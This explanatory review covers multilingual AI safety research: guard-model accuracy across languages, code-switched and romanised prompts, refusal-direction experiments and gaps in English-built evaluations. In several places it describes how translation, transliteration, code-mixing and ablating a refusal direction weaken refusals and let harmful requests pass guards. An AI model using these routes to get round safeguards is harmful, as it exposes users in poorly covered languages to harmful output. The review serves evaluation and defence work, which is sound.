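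A high F1 can also be misleading. About 95% of the items in the response version of RTP-LX are harmful. Granite Guardian had the highest F1 there, 97, with a recall of 99.99%, but its precision equaled the share of harmful items, so it must have flagged practically everything. In a product, such a guard would block nearly every harmless answer.

Averages over many languages hide differences between them. In preliminary tests for *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a team at Alibaba found weaker safety performance in the Slavic, Uralic, Afro-Asiatic and Austronesian language families. These families include Russian, Arabic and Indonesian, which have far more speakers and online text than most languages researchers call low-resource.

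### Rules and conversations in African languages

In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as output classifiers in ten African languages. They started from English questions that 155 experts in six African countries had written to provoke harmful answers. The experts included health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules on how a chatbot should answer it in that country. Two other models then wrote a pair of short conversations, one in which the chatbot follows the rules and one in which it breaks at least one of them.

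In one example, a Nigerian user has heard that pastors are rich and asks whether to become one. The chatbot's rules forbid presenting the job as a quick way to wealth, and it breaks them by saying that having one's own ministry could be lucrative. A guard has to determine from the conversation whether the chatbot followed the rules.

Abdullahi and colleagues translated the material with Google Translate and compared three conditions: everything in English, the conversation in an African language with the rules in English, and both in the African language. The table gives F1 for nine of the 15 models.

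| Model | All in English | Conversation translated | Conversation and rules translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Guards with fixed categories* | | | |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| Qwen3Guard | 64 | 30 | 42 |
| PolyGuard | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| CultureGuard | 87 | 70 | 67 |
| *Guards that take written rules* | | | |
| DynaGuard | 82 | 68 | 75 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95 | 81 | 52 |
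| *General-purpose models* | | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 88 | 77 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98 | 83 | 81 |

Of the 15 models, all but PolyGuard did worse when the conversation was in an African language. But these scores mean different things for different kinds of guard.

Qwen3Guard and the other guards in the first group learned a fixed list of harms, which doesn't cover rules such as a ban on chatbots praising pastors' earnings. Qwen3Guard therefore couldn't do the task properly even in English, before its score fell from 64 to 30. The score then rose by 12 points when the rules were translated too, although the conversations were the same. It wouldn't have changed if Qwen3Guard had never seen the rules, so they were probably part of the text it had to classify. Its three scores are weak evidence of how well it recognises harm in African languages.

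PolyGuard's steady scores are no better as evidence. The conversations came in pairs, so half of them broke the rules, at least before Abdullahi and colleagues removed poor translations. On a balanced set, a guard that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of 67:

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

PolyGuard scored below that in all three conditions, and CultureGuard only matched it when everything was in an African language. Abdullahi and colleagues found that both guards missed the most violations in English. After translation, CultureGuard missed fewer violations but its F1 fell by about 20 points, so it must have raised many more false alarms. The researchers suggest that multilingual training may have weakened these guards in English. A simpler explanation is that both flag text in unfamiliar languages more readily.

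The models that can apply written rules provide better evidence. All seven general-purpose models scored at least 94 in English, so they could do the task, but they scored between 69 and 88 when the conversations were translated and the rules stayed in English. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, a guard that takes written rules as part of its input, dropped from 97 to 85.

Some of that drop probably comes from Google Translate, because a conversation keeps its violation label even if the translation loses the sentence that broke a rule. Abdullahi and colleagues had an automatic grader score each translation and kept only the pairs in which both the rules and the conversation scored above 70 out of 100. They chose this threshold with one native speaker each of Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa, who checked 20 samples apiece, and applied it to the other languages without native-speaker checks. Only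 98 of 388 Igbo items passed, and Nyanja ended up with 39, so the results for some languages rest on little text.

Error rates still differ noticeably between languages. With English rules, the selected models misjudged 19% of the Swahili conversations and 41% of those in Ewe, a language of Ghana for which all 345 test items remained after filtering.

Translating the rules usually lowered scores, with 11 of the 15 models doing worse in the third condition than in the second. gpt-oss-safeguard 120B dropped from 81 to 52. Google Translate had handled the rules less well than the conversations. In Yoruba, its translations averaged 54 for the rules and 92 for the conversations before filtering. A company that writes its own rules can avoid much of this loss by giving them to the guard in English, whatever language its users write in.

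### Changing only the language of the request

In most of these tests, researchers translated the text the guard had to judge, so translation errors could affect the results. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, avoided this problem for agent guards. An AI agent carries out tasks by calling tools, for instance to send an email or make a payment, and an agent guard checks each call before it happens. An agent guard is closest to an output classifier because it judges what the model is about to do, but it also reads the user's request.

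Demirkiran and Ernstberger's benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, has 1,220 steps from recorded agent tasks, 352 of them unsafe. The tasks follow 58 user instructions. Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated only these instructions, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. The agent's reasoning, the tool results, the proposed action and its label stayed the same. If a guard's verdict on a step changes, the cause must be the language of the instruction, how it happened to be worded or the guard's randomness.

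To separate these causes, the researchers also changed only the spacing in each English instruction, as a placebo, and reworded each instruction in English six ways. Rewording changed the verdicts of general-purpose models by at most 1.4 percentage points more than the placebo did. Translation had a larger effect. In nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), the average share of changed verdicts, after subtracting the placebo's effect, rose from 1.5 percentage points in French to 4.4 in Amharic.

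A changed verdict can be a new miss or a new false alarm. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested 19 guards, including one control and one model that blocked so little that they set it aside. Among the rest, results tended to vary with size:

- Every statistically significant loss of recall was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The worst was 7.4 points, in Amharic.
- Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters lost no recall, but most of them blocked more harmless steps, up to 5.0 points more.
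- The three frontier models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.2, shifted by about one point at most.

The guard whose performance fell most missed 46% of unsafe steps with English instructions and about 53% with Amharic ones. Most of its misses were therefore not caused by the language of the request.

How readily a guard blocks things may matter more than its size. The four guards that lost recall had caught between 41% and 86% of unsafe steps in English. Two guards with only 4 billion parameters had caught 99% and 100%, and they lost no recall. They also blocked 37% and 67% of harmless steps, and a guard that blocks this much is unlikely to start missing attacks. In English, most of the mid-sized guards also had recall close to 100% and blocked about a third of harmless steps.

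Guards trained specifically to check agents were the least stable. ShieldAgent changed 12% of its verdicts when the instruction was in Swahili, compared with under 2% for the placebo. Many of these changes were improvements, since it had blocked 44% of harmless steps in English and fewer in every other language. The effect on a single task can also be much larger than the average. When a user asked in Turkish for a highly rated hotel in Paris, TS-Guard, another of these guards, went from blocking 12% of the agent's steps to 92%.

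The statistics are less certain than you would expect from 1,220 steps, because a few instructions have so much influence. Demirkiran and Ernstberger calculated their margins of error as if the 589 recorded tasks were separate cases, though the tasks share 58 instructions, and the researchers acknowledge the margins are probably too narrow. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, so they checked those translations by having a model translate them back into English.

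The frontier models' stability offers limited reassurance. Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.2 weren't tested in Swahili or Amharic, so Gemini 3.8 Flash is the only one with results in low-resource languages, and it had also produced the translations. More importantly, Gemini gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons when the researchers removed the user's request. It was deciding from the agent's reasoning and actions, which were still in English. The language of the request therefore couldn't affect its verdicts, and its score is no evidence that it would recognise harm written in Amharic.

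## What happens when languages or scripts are mixed?

Most of the tests described so far used text in one language and its usual script, but many people don't write that way. According to *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), most people are multilingual and most multilingual people code-switch. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites a study of Indian Twitter users in which the share who preferred Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, rose from 44.9% in 2014 to 56.3% after 2020.

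Safeguards that handle mixed languages or scripts badly leave a gap for ordinary users as well as attackers. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, found that ten leading models gave undesirable answers to harmful requests more often when the requests mixed languages than when they were in English.

People may mix languages more often than a developer's chat logs show. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) points out that people who expect a system to understand only some of their languages have a reason to use only those.

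### How a model reads unfamiliar text

A tokenizer splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and a language model or classifier turns each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Common words usually get their own piece, while the tokenizer breaks rare words into fragments that mean little by themselves. A classifier trained on clean text in single languages can then fail on mixed text in several ways.

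The tokenizer may cover every word in code-switched text, but the classifier's training data rarely contains a threatening word in one language surrounded by words in another. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025) estimated how much each word influenced a model and found that the words most important for safety lost influence in mixed-language prompts.

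Transliteration changes the spelling that the tokenizer receives. People who type romanised Bengali, meaning Bengali in Latin letters, spell it roughly as it sounds, and not always in the same way, so the tokenizer produces fragments that rarely have that meaning in the model's training data. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) notes that romanised Hindi is much more common in public text collections than romanised Kannada or Telugu.

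Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, blends English with Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. The tokenizer handles its English words, but some of them have local meanings that a classifier trained on standard English will misread.

Translationese, text that reads like a translation, uses one language and ordinary spelling but has odd phrasing. Since so much non-English safety data is translated, some guards may handle it better than text written by native speakers.

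*Code-Switching Information Retrieval* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how mixing languages affects embeddings in search. Researchers who know all three languages mixed Chinese or Japanese into English queries and left the documents unchanged. With Chinese, the average score of e5-large-v2, a mainly English model, fell from 47.2 to 35.3. The largest multilingual model's score fell less, from 69.9 to 66.2. In e5's embeddings, the mixed queries formed a separate cluster from the English queries with the same meaning.

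Zeng and colleagues added common Chinese or Japanese words to the vocabularies of two English models to find out how much of this was due to the tokenizer. This recovered 62% to 69% of the loss with Chinese and 35% to 41% with Japanese, so vocabulary explains much but not all of the problem.

This is only indirect evidence about safety. A search engine ranks thousands of documents, so small shifts in an embedding can change the order, while a guard only has to classify a text as safe or unsafe. In a broader set of tests, mixing in Japanese cut e5's score from 60 to 26 when it reordered search results, but only from 60 to 55 when it classified pairs of texts. A guard's embeddings could therefore shift considerably without changing many of its verdicts.

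The search tests also left out romanised text, which may need separate tests. *PolyRoute* (2026) tested how well models sort requests by type. A multilingual model beat an English-based one by 16.1 points on text in its usual script, but trailed it by 5.1 points on romanised and mixed text. The 5.1-point gap could be due to chance, since it is based on only 156 items.

### The same request in three written forms

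Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues made this comparison for safety in *BanglaShield* (2026). They took 2,049 test prompts in Bengali script, 1,351 of them unsafe, and used software to produce two more versions of each, one romanised and one mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. Both versions kept the original prompt's label. The table gives the miss rates.

| System | Bengali script | Mixed | Romanised |
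|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six LLMs used as classifiers | 47% | 49% | 63% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57% | 60% | 52% |
| PolyGuard | 33% | 35% | 60% |
| IndicGuard | 30% | 32% | 63% |

Mixing made little difference, but romanisation roughly doubled the share of unsafe prompts missed by IndicGuard, which covers ten Indian languages, and PolyGuard, whose training data includes some real multilingual conversations. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer prompts when they were romanised, though it missed more than half in every form. The miss rates are high partly because Kabir and colleagues count insults as unsafe even when they don't ask for anything.

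The six LLMs also answered the unsafe prompts. Four of them complied with harmful requests 3 to 9 percentage points more often after romanisation. The other two complied much less often, but they also became far worse at responding suitably to merely offensive messages, so they probably no longer understood the text.

Kabir and colleagues then trained a small classifier on one written form at a time and scored it on macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for four levels of severity. The version trained only on Bengali script scored 87 on that script and 39 on romanised text. The version trained only on romanised text scored 80 on romanised text and 45 on Bengali script. A version trained on all three forms scored at least 84 on each. Much of the loss therefore came from missing training data, which a developer can add.

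That last version missed at most 1% of unsafe prompts, but the test probably overstates its accuracy. Of the 698 safe prompts, 576 are customer complaints that Kabir and colleagues made from product reviews using fixed templates. A classifier could do well by labelling as unsafe any prompt that doesn't look like a complaint. Nobody checked the romanised and mixed prompts by hand, so results on what people really type may differ.

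### Four kinds of change in 18 languages

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested refusals in more languages. The researchers applied four kinds of change to 385 harmful English prompts in 18 languages. They sorted the languages into four tiers by how much training text exists, with English and Spanish in tier 1 and Yoruba and Guaraní in tier 4. Three small open models from 2024 answered the prompts: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. The percentages below are the shares of prompts that a model did not refuse.

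| Kind of change | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain translation | About 8% in tier 1 (Llama) | Tier 4 averages of about 35% (Aya), 55% (Qwen) and 80% (Llama) |
| Translationese | 51% in one language, against 14% for plain translation | 48% in one language, against 15% for plain translation |
| Transliteration | 84–99% in three languages with other scripts, 0% in French | 0% in two tier 4 languages (Aya and Qwen) |
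| Code-switching | Moderate to high | 42–85% in three tier 4 languages (Aya and Llama) |

With plain translation, refusals weakened as languages became less well covered. Translationese made the largest difference in the middle tiers. Transliteration had its largest effect on languages normally written in other scripts, and the effect of code-switching varied least between tiers. Ifebi and colleagues, who also examined the models' internal activations, argue that refusal fails differently under each kind of change.

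Refusals also dropped sharply from tier 2 to tier 3. Llama mostly refused in 75% of the combinations of language and change in tier 2, but in only 31% of those in tier 3. For Qwen, the share fell from 88% to 50%.

These rates overstate the harm because any answer that isn't a refusal counts as a successful attack. For plain translation into Yoruba, Ifebi and colleagues report a rate of 100% for Llama 3.1 8B. The same model seldom understood Yoruba prompts in the Nigerian study described earlier. That study used different prompts, but most of the model's unrefused Yoruba answers in *Minionese* were probably useless too. Ifebi and colleagues' filter for incoherent responses checked things such as language and length, not whether the answer addressed the request. The code-switching rates are less affected because those prompts are partly in English.

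The transliteration results are also hard to accept as they stand. The two tier 4 languages where Qwen's rate was 0% already use the Latin alphabet, so there was little to convert, yet its rates with plain translation were 90% and 75%. A fault in the conversion or the scoring seems more likely than an effect of script. Qwen also refused romanised Russian more often than English, which doesn't fit the claim that romanising other scripts weakens refusals.

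Some tests count confusion as safety. In Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a small volunteer project, researchers gave the multilingual model Tiny Aya Global harmful prompts that mixed languages. If its responses had been scored only as safe or unsafe, 96% would have counted as safe, but the model refused only 66% of the prompts. In about 30% of cases it was confused, for example answering in the wrong language or translating the prompt.

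Confusion may also explain a result that seems to contradict the Bengali one. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages and found that jailbreak success fell from 75.5% in the usual script to 41.6% in romanised text and 48.8% in mixed text. However, the underlying tasks were harmless, and the models had to answer in a fixed format. A malformed answer counted as a failed jailbreak, so a model that couldn't read the romanised text could look safer. When models could answer freely, nearly every jailbreak succeeded.

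### Guards on Singlish

In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built RabakBench, a test for guards in Singapore. They collected Singlish comments from local web forums and turned some into chatbot requests. They also had LLMs write Singlish texts that five existing guards would misjudge, and a person removed texts that made no sense or didn't fit local usage.

Six people fluent in Singlish labelled 50 of the texts for six categories of harm. Chua and colleagues compared six LLMs' labels with these, chose the three models that agreed best, and used their majority vote to label all 1,341 texts. Each of the three had a Cohen's kappa between 0.68 and 0.72 with the human labels, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Chua and colleagues appear to have used the same 50 texts both to choose the models and to check them, which would overstate the agreement.

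GPT-4o mini then translated the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, guided by 20 examples for each language that professionals had checked. Each translation kept the label of its Singlish original. The table gives F1 scores for two commercial services, AWS Bedrock and Perspective, and six open guards.

| Guard | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 67 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
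| Perspective API | 38 | 50 | 24 | 1 |
| DuoGuard | 42 | 58 | 36 | 44 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55 | 53 | 53 | 47 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61 | 54 | 66 | 74 |
| WildGuard | 79 | 69 | 39 | 2 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 79 | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 82 | 87 | 82 | 77 |

Three other commercial services, from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, averaged 51, 66 and 70 across the four languages.

About 77% of the texts are unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 87, equal to the best score in the table. The test is therefore better for identifying guards that miss nearly all unsafe texts in a language than for ranking the good ones. It also favours some guards over others. Llama Guard 3 and the services from AWS, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the five that the LLMs had tried to fool, while gpt-oss-safeguard was given the test's own definitions of harm as its rules.

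Singlish was often not the hardest of the four languages in RabakBench. WildGuard scored 79 on Singlish and 2 on Tamil, probably because Singlish shares much of its vocabulary with English. Chua and colleagues point out that WildGuard averaged 86 on standard English tests and 47 on RabakBench, but most of that drop comes from Malay and Tamil. RabakBench has no standard English version of the same texts, so it can't show how much the Singlish itself lowered the scores.

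The guards also raised false alarms. Most of the guards treated a common Singlish expression of frustration as a serious risk of self-harm, although the human annotators recognised it as exaggeration.

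## Why does safety learned in English weaken in other languages?

There are three main explanations, and more than one may be true of the same model.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Too little safety data in the language | The model recognises harmful requests but often answers them anyway. A little safety training, or a small adjustment inside the model, restores refusals. |
| Too little text of any kind in the language | The model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and it also does worse at ordinary tasks. Safety training alone helps little. |
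| Ideas of harm that differ between places | The model refuses translated English requests but misses harms specific to a place, even in a language it knows well. |

Refusal rates can't show whether a model lacks safety data or general text in a language, because the model answers harmful requests in both cases. The statistical model of Zhang and colleagues has the same limit, since it uses only responses. Researchers therefore examine the internals of open models to distinguish the two causes.

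### What a refusal direction is

At each layer of its network, a language model represents text as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A direction is a particular pattern across those numbers. To find the refusal direction, researchers average the activations over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, then subtract:

*r* = (average on harmful requests) − (average on harmless requests)

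A request's score is the amount of this pattern in its own activations *h*(*x*):

*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *r* / |*r*|

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed in English that one pattern in a chat model's activations governs refusal. Removing the pattern largely stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These experiments provide causal evidence, unlike a correlation between the pattern and refusal, which could arise if something else caused both.

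### The same direction in many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages and repeated the experiment. Removing the English direction made models answer far more harmful requests in every language. Removing directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, and models answered around 90% or more of harmful requests in most languages. Adding the English direction had the opposite effect. Google's Gemma 2 9B answered no harmful requests in most languages, and the share it answered in Yoruba fell from 58% to 28%.

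These results are causal, but Wang and colleagues have only correlational evidence for why refusals still fail outside English. They found that harmful and harmless prompts form less distinct clusters in other languages than in English. The silhouette score they used is 1 for perfectly separate clusters and about 0 for overlapping ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. Yet it answered 3.5% of harmful requests in German and 82.9% in Yoruba, so cluster separation alone can't explain the gap.

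In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) points out that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study, and she tests Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik as well, using Qwen2.5 14B. Adding the English refusal direction cut the share of harmful requests the model answered from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

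Ivanova also concludes that directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any language. This seems too strong for Tajik, because removing the Tajik direction raised the share of harmful requests answered from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English. The method may also partly explain the weak directions, because a model that answers nine in ten harmful requests in a language produces few refusals from which to extract the pattern.

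Adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so restoring refusals this way doesn't prove that the model recognised the harm. To test recognition, researchers have to check its responses to both harmful and harmless requests.

### How a shared direction can be too weak

A model could recognise harm and still not refuse. As an invented example, suppose it refuses any request that scores above 5, and that scores vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1.

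| Invented example | English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, harmful requests | 8 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Average score, harmless requests | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Harmful requests refused | 99.9% | 16% | 0.6% |
| Harmful requests refused after adding 3 to every score | – | 98% | 69% |
| Harmless requests refused after adding 3 to every score | – | 2% | 50% |

In language A, harmful requests nearly always score higher than harmless ones, but most of the harmful ones score below a threshold that works for English. Adding 3 to every score fixes this. In language B, the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap so much that the same change makes the model refuse half of the harmless ones.

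A lack of safety data would produce scores something like those in language A, and a lack of general text would produce scores something like those in language B. This match is only approximate, because poor understanding could also lower the scores in A. Only an experiment that varies the training data, such as the one in *The Language Barrier*, can test the causes directly.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that much of the gap seems to arise because models detect harmful requests in low-resource languages but fail to refuse them. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 88% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 44% in six low-resource ones. The researchers then scored requests along a direction in the models' activations, which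 they had computed from the high-resource languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. Harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and the researchers had to add more of the direction to maximize refusals in the low-resource languages.

They next trained a small classifier on the activations to decide when to add the direction and when to remove it. They calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 44% to 67%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 10% to 13%. This is causal evidence that many failures happen even though the model has some ability to recognise harmful requests. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports a similar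 recovery in Igala, Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba on models with up to 70 billion parameters, using only English activations.

However, Aziz and colleagues took their harmless prompts from a collection of everyday instructions. These differed from the harmful prompts in subject and style as well as harm, which may explain some of the separation. After the intervention, nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures were requests that the classifier had wrongly labelled harmless. In two thirds of Qwen's, the classifier had correctly labelled the request harmful and the direction had been added, but the model still didn't refuse.

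Ifebi and colleagues used a stricter comparison in *Minionese*, pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one that differed only in the harmful phrase. For each language, they trained a simple classifier on the models' activations to tell the two apart. The classifiers worked well in the three better-covered tiers, even in languages such as Hindi, where the models often failed to refuse. In Yoruba and Zulu, they did little better than chance in the later layers. Those classifiers were trained on Yoruba and Zulu examples, so a mismatch with English can't explain the result. The models appear to lose the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts, as in language B.

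Ifebi and colleagues also measured the angle between each language's pattern for harm and the English pattern. It was 40° to 65° in the best-covered languages and close to 90° in the least covered. Only a fraction cos *θ* of a signal at an angle *θ* to the English pattern counts towards refusal, which is 64% at 50° and 5% at 87°.

These angles don't fully explain the failures. Models refuse reliably in German and French despite sizeable angles. Unrelated patterns in thousands of dimensions are also nearly always close to 90° apart, so a noisy estimate can look like a real difference. Ifebi and colleagues acknowledge that their internal evidence is correlational.

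### Four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found a much weaker connection to English. They translated harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the translations. For each language ℓ, the researchers subtracted the average activation on safe text from the average on harmful questions. They then calculated how much of the English direction the result contained:

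retained share = (*r*ₑₙ · *r*ℓ) ÷ (*r*ₑₙ · *r*ₑₙ)

A share of 100% would mean the full English signal was present, and a negative share means the pattern pointed slightly in the opposite direction.

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

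This seems to contradict Aziz and colleagues, who tested the same Llama and Qwen models in Amharic and Swahili and found that scores on a shared direction still separated harmful from harmless requests. The choice of safe text probably explains part of the disagreement. Aziz and colleagues translated one set of harmless prompts into every language. Oppong and colleagues took their safe text from different datasets, including a translation corpus for Twi and a collection of instructions for Swahili, so their patterns reflect differences between the datasets as well as harm. Oppong and colleagues also compared all the models at layer 16, while Aziz and colleagues chose the layer where removing the direction most reduced refusals.

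The two studies do agree about Llama in Swahili. Of the four combinations of model and language that both tested, it retained the most English signal and refused the largest share of harmful requests, 39%. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational because they measured the activations without changing them.

They also tested whether local ideas of harm matter, by having native speakers rewrite the translated questions to suit local usage. The rewritten questions produced almost the same pattern as the literal ones, with a cosine similarity between 0.95 and 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. This is weak evidence against the cultural explanation, because both patterns were calculated by subtracting the same safe text, which makes them look more alike, and because some rewrites were slight. In one Swahili example, only the word for "fake" changed.

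Aziz and colleagues provide a better test with IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts in Indonesian and related languages that includes local religious, ethnic and political risks. Without intervention, the three models refused only 6% to 16% of the prompts. The classifier on their activations missed 2% to 3% of the 1,316 prompts about harms specific to the region. The models therefore seem to represent much of this harm even when they don't refuse. But the harmless prompts used to test the classifier were translated everyday instructions, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier can tell a harmful question about Indonesian religion from an innocent one.

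### Why guard models may share the gap

Developers usually build guard models by fine-tuning existing language models. Meta built Llama Guard 3 from Llama 3.1 8B, and Google and Alibaba built ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard from their own Gemma and Qwen models. If a developer uses Llama Guard 3 to screen requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the guard and the model it protects started as the same network. Models from different companies may also share weaknesses, because they learn from much of the same public web text. Each of the six low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues studied makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers use for pretraining.

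Shared pretraining, like shared English safety data, is therefore a common cause of these language gaps. Even if a guard's makers collect entirely new safety examples, they may still start from a model that reads Yoruba poorly or gives harmful Yoruba text a low score.

Aziz and colleagues trained classifiers on the chat models' activations. These classifiers are in effect small guards, so they provide the closest evidence. When their thresholds were set only on high-resource languages, they often worked poorly in low-resource ones, especially for Qwen and Llama. One or two harmful and harmless examples from a low-resource language often improved their performance in it. A guard with a threshold set on English could likewise miss many harmful requests in another language while raising few false alarms, as in language A.

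Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference*, work out when a new classifier can repair such a gap if the underlying model stays fixed. It can if the signal for harm is distinct from the changes that translation makes to a layer's activations. If those changes can fully imitate the signal, no linear classifier on that layer can remove their effect without also losing the signal. Between these two cases, an exact repair exists but amplifies noise too much to be useful. Their tests mostly use artificial data. On the one real multilingual model they tried, the exact repair made results worse on new examples, while a less exact one did not.

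Fine-tuning a guard usually also changes the underlying model, so new safety data may help more than this theory implies. Qwen3Guard, for example, did almost as well on PolyGuardPrompts requests as on English ones, though that test includes no low-resource languages. A guard and a chat model built on the same base model could both fail in a language where the base model has lost the distinction between harmful and harmless text, even if their safety datasets did not overlap. Ifebi and colleagues' results suggest that this distinction is lost in Yoruba and Zulu.

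Even when safety layers share a base model, one can work in a language where another fails. Qwen2.5 7B refused only 4% of harmful requests in Amharic, but Aziz and colleagues' calibrated classifier, which used the same model's activations, flagged 84% of them.

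## Can evaluations built in English detect the gap?

Researchers found most of the gaps measured so far by using English prompts and their translations, so evaluations built in English can detect some gaps. They can also miss or exaggerate a gap if the developer leaves a language out of the test, a prompt changes meaning in translation, or the LLM judge misreads the answer. These problems tend to be worst in low-resource languages, where refusals and classifiers are often weakest too.

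### Languages and harms that nobody tests

An evaluation gives no information about the languages it leaves out. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a test represents and the people who use the system. It compares safety benchmarks with pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. In 2020, after decades of clinical use, researchers reported that the devices read dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The calibration was sound for the people it included, so repeating it on similar people wouldn't have exposed the problem.

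The same paper applies this argument to automated red-teaming, in which software generates and varies attack prompts. The software searches a list of known harms faster and more cheaply than people do, but the paper argues that it won't detect when a harm is missing from the list. This is convincing for software that only varies existing prompts, though less certain for a language model asked to suggest new harms, since the model may have been trained on a good deal of text about Nigerian or Indonesian politics. The paper accepts that its claim would fail if an automated attacker restricted to an English-centred list found local harms as often as local evaluators do, but its small experiment tests a different prediction.

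Developers can also learn about untested languages from failures after release. However, the databases that collect these incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so developers are less likely to hear about a failure in Igbo than about the same failure in English.

### Prompts that change in translation

Zhang and colleagues had one native speaker each of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rate the translations in MultiJail from 1 (unintelligible) to 5 (excellent). The speakers rated 945 pairs of English and translated prompts, 315 in each language. They judged 40 pairs poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. Together these make up 11% of the pairs, which is high for a dataset that native speakers are supposed to have translated.

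A few translation errors changed the question entirely. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. In Bengali, a question about selling drugs to children became one about selling them medicine. These were two of six severe mistranslations among the 50 most extreme values of *τ*, the difficulty specific to one prompt in one language. Only about two poorly rated prompt-language pairs would be expected there by chance. All six had a positive *τ*, meaning models looked less safe on them than the rest of the data predicted, so these errors exaggerated the gap.

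Mistranslation had little effect on the dataset as a whole. The average *τ* was 0.58 for badly translated pairs, rated 1 or 2, and 0.13 for pairs rated 4 or 5. But the badly translated pairs make up only 4% of the dataset, so they raise the overall average by about 0.02. Zhang and colleagues also scored the translations with automatic quality measures, whose correlation with *τ* was about −0.10. Squaring that gives the 1% of variation mentioned earlier.

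The automatic measures are crude, so they may understate the effect. Their average correlation with native speakers' ratings was 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and only 0.09 in Chinese. But the native speakers' ratings also had almost no correlation with *τ* (−0.01), so bad translation is unlikely to explain much of the gap in those three languages. No native speaker rated the translations in Swahili or Javanese, the languages with the largest shares of prompts that were harder than in English.

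A prompt can also change even when the translation is perfect. The native speakers reviewed 30 pairs with the top translation rating but an extreme *τ*, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some prompts mentioned American institutions, such as the FBI or Social Security numbers, that mean little elsewhere. Five seemed less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than in English.

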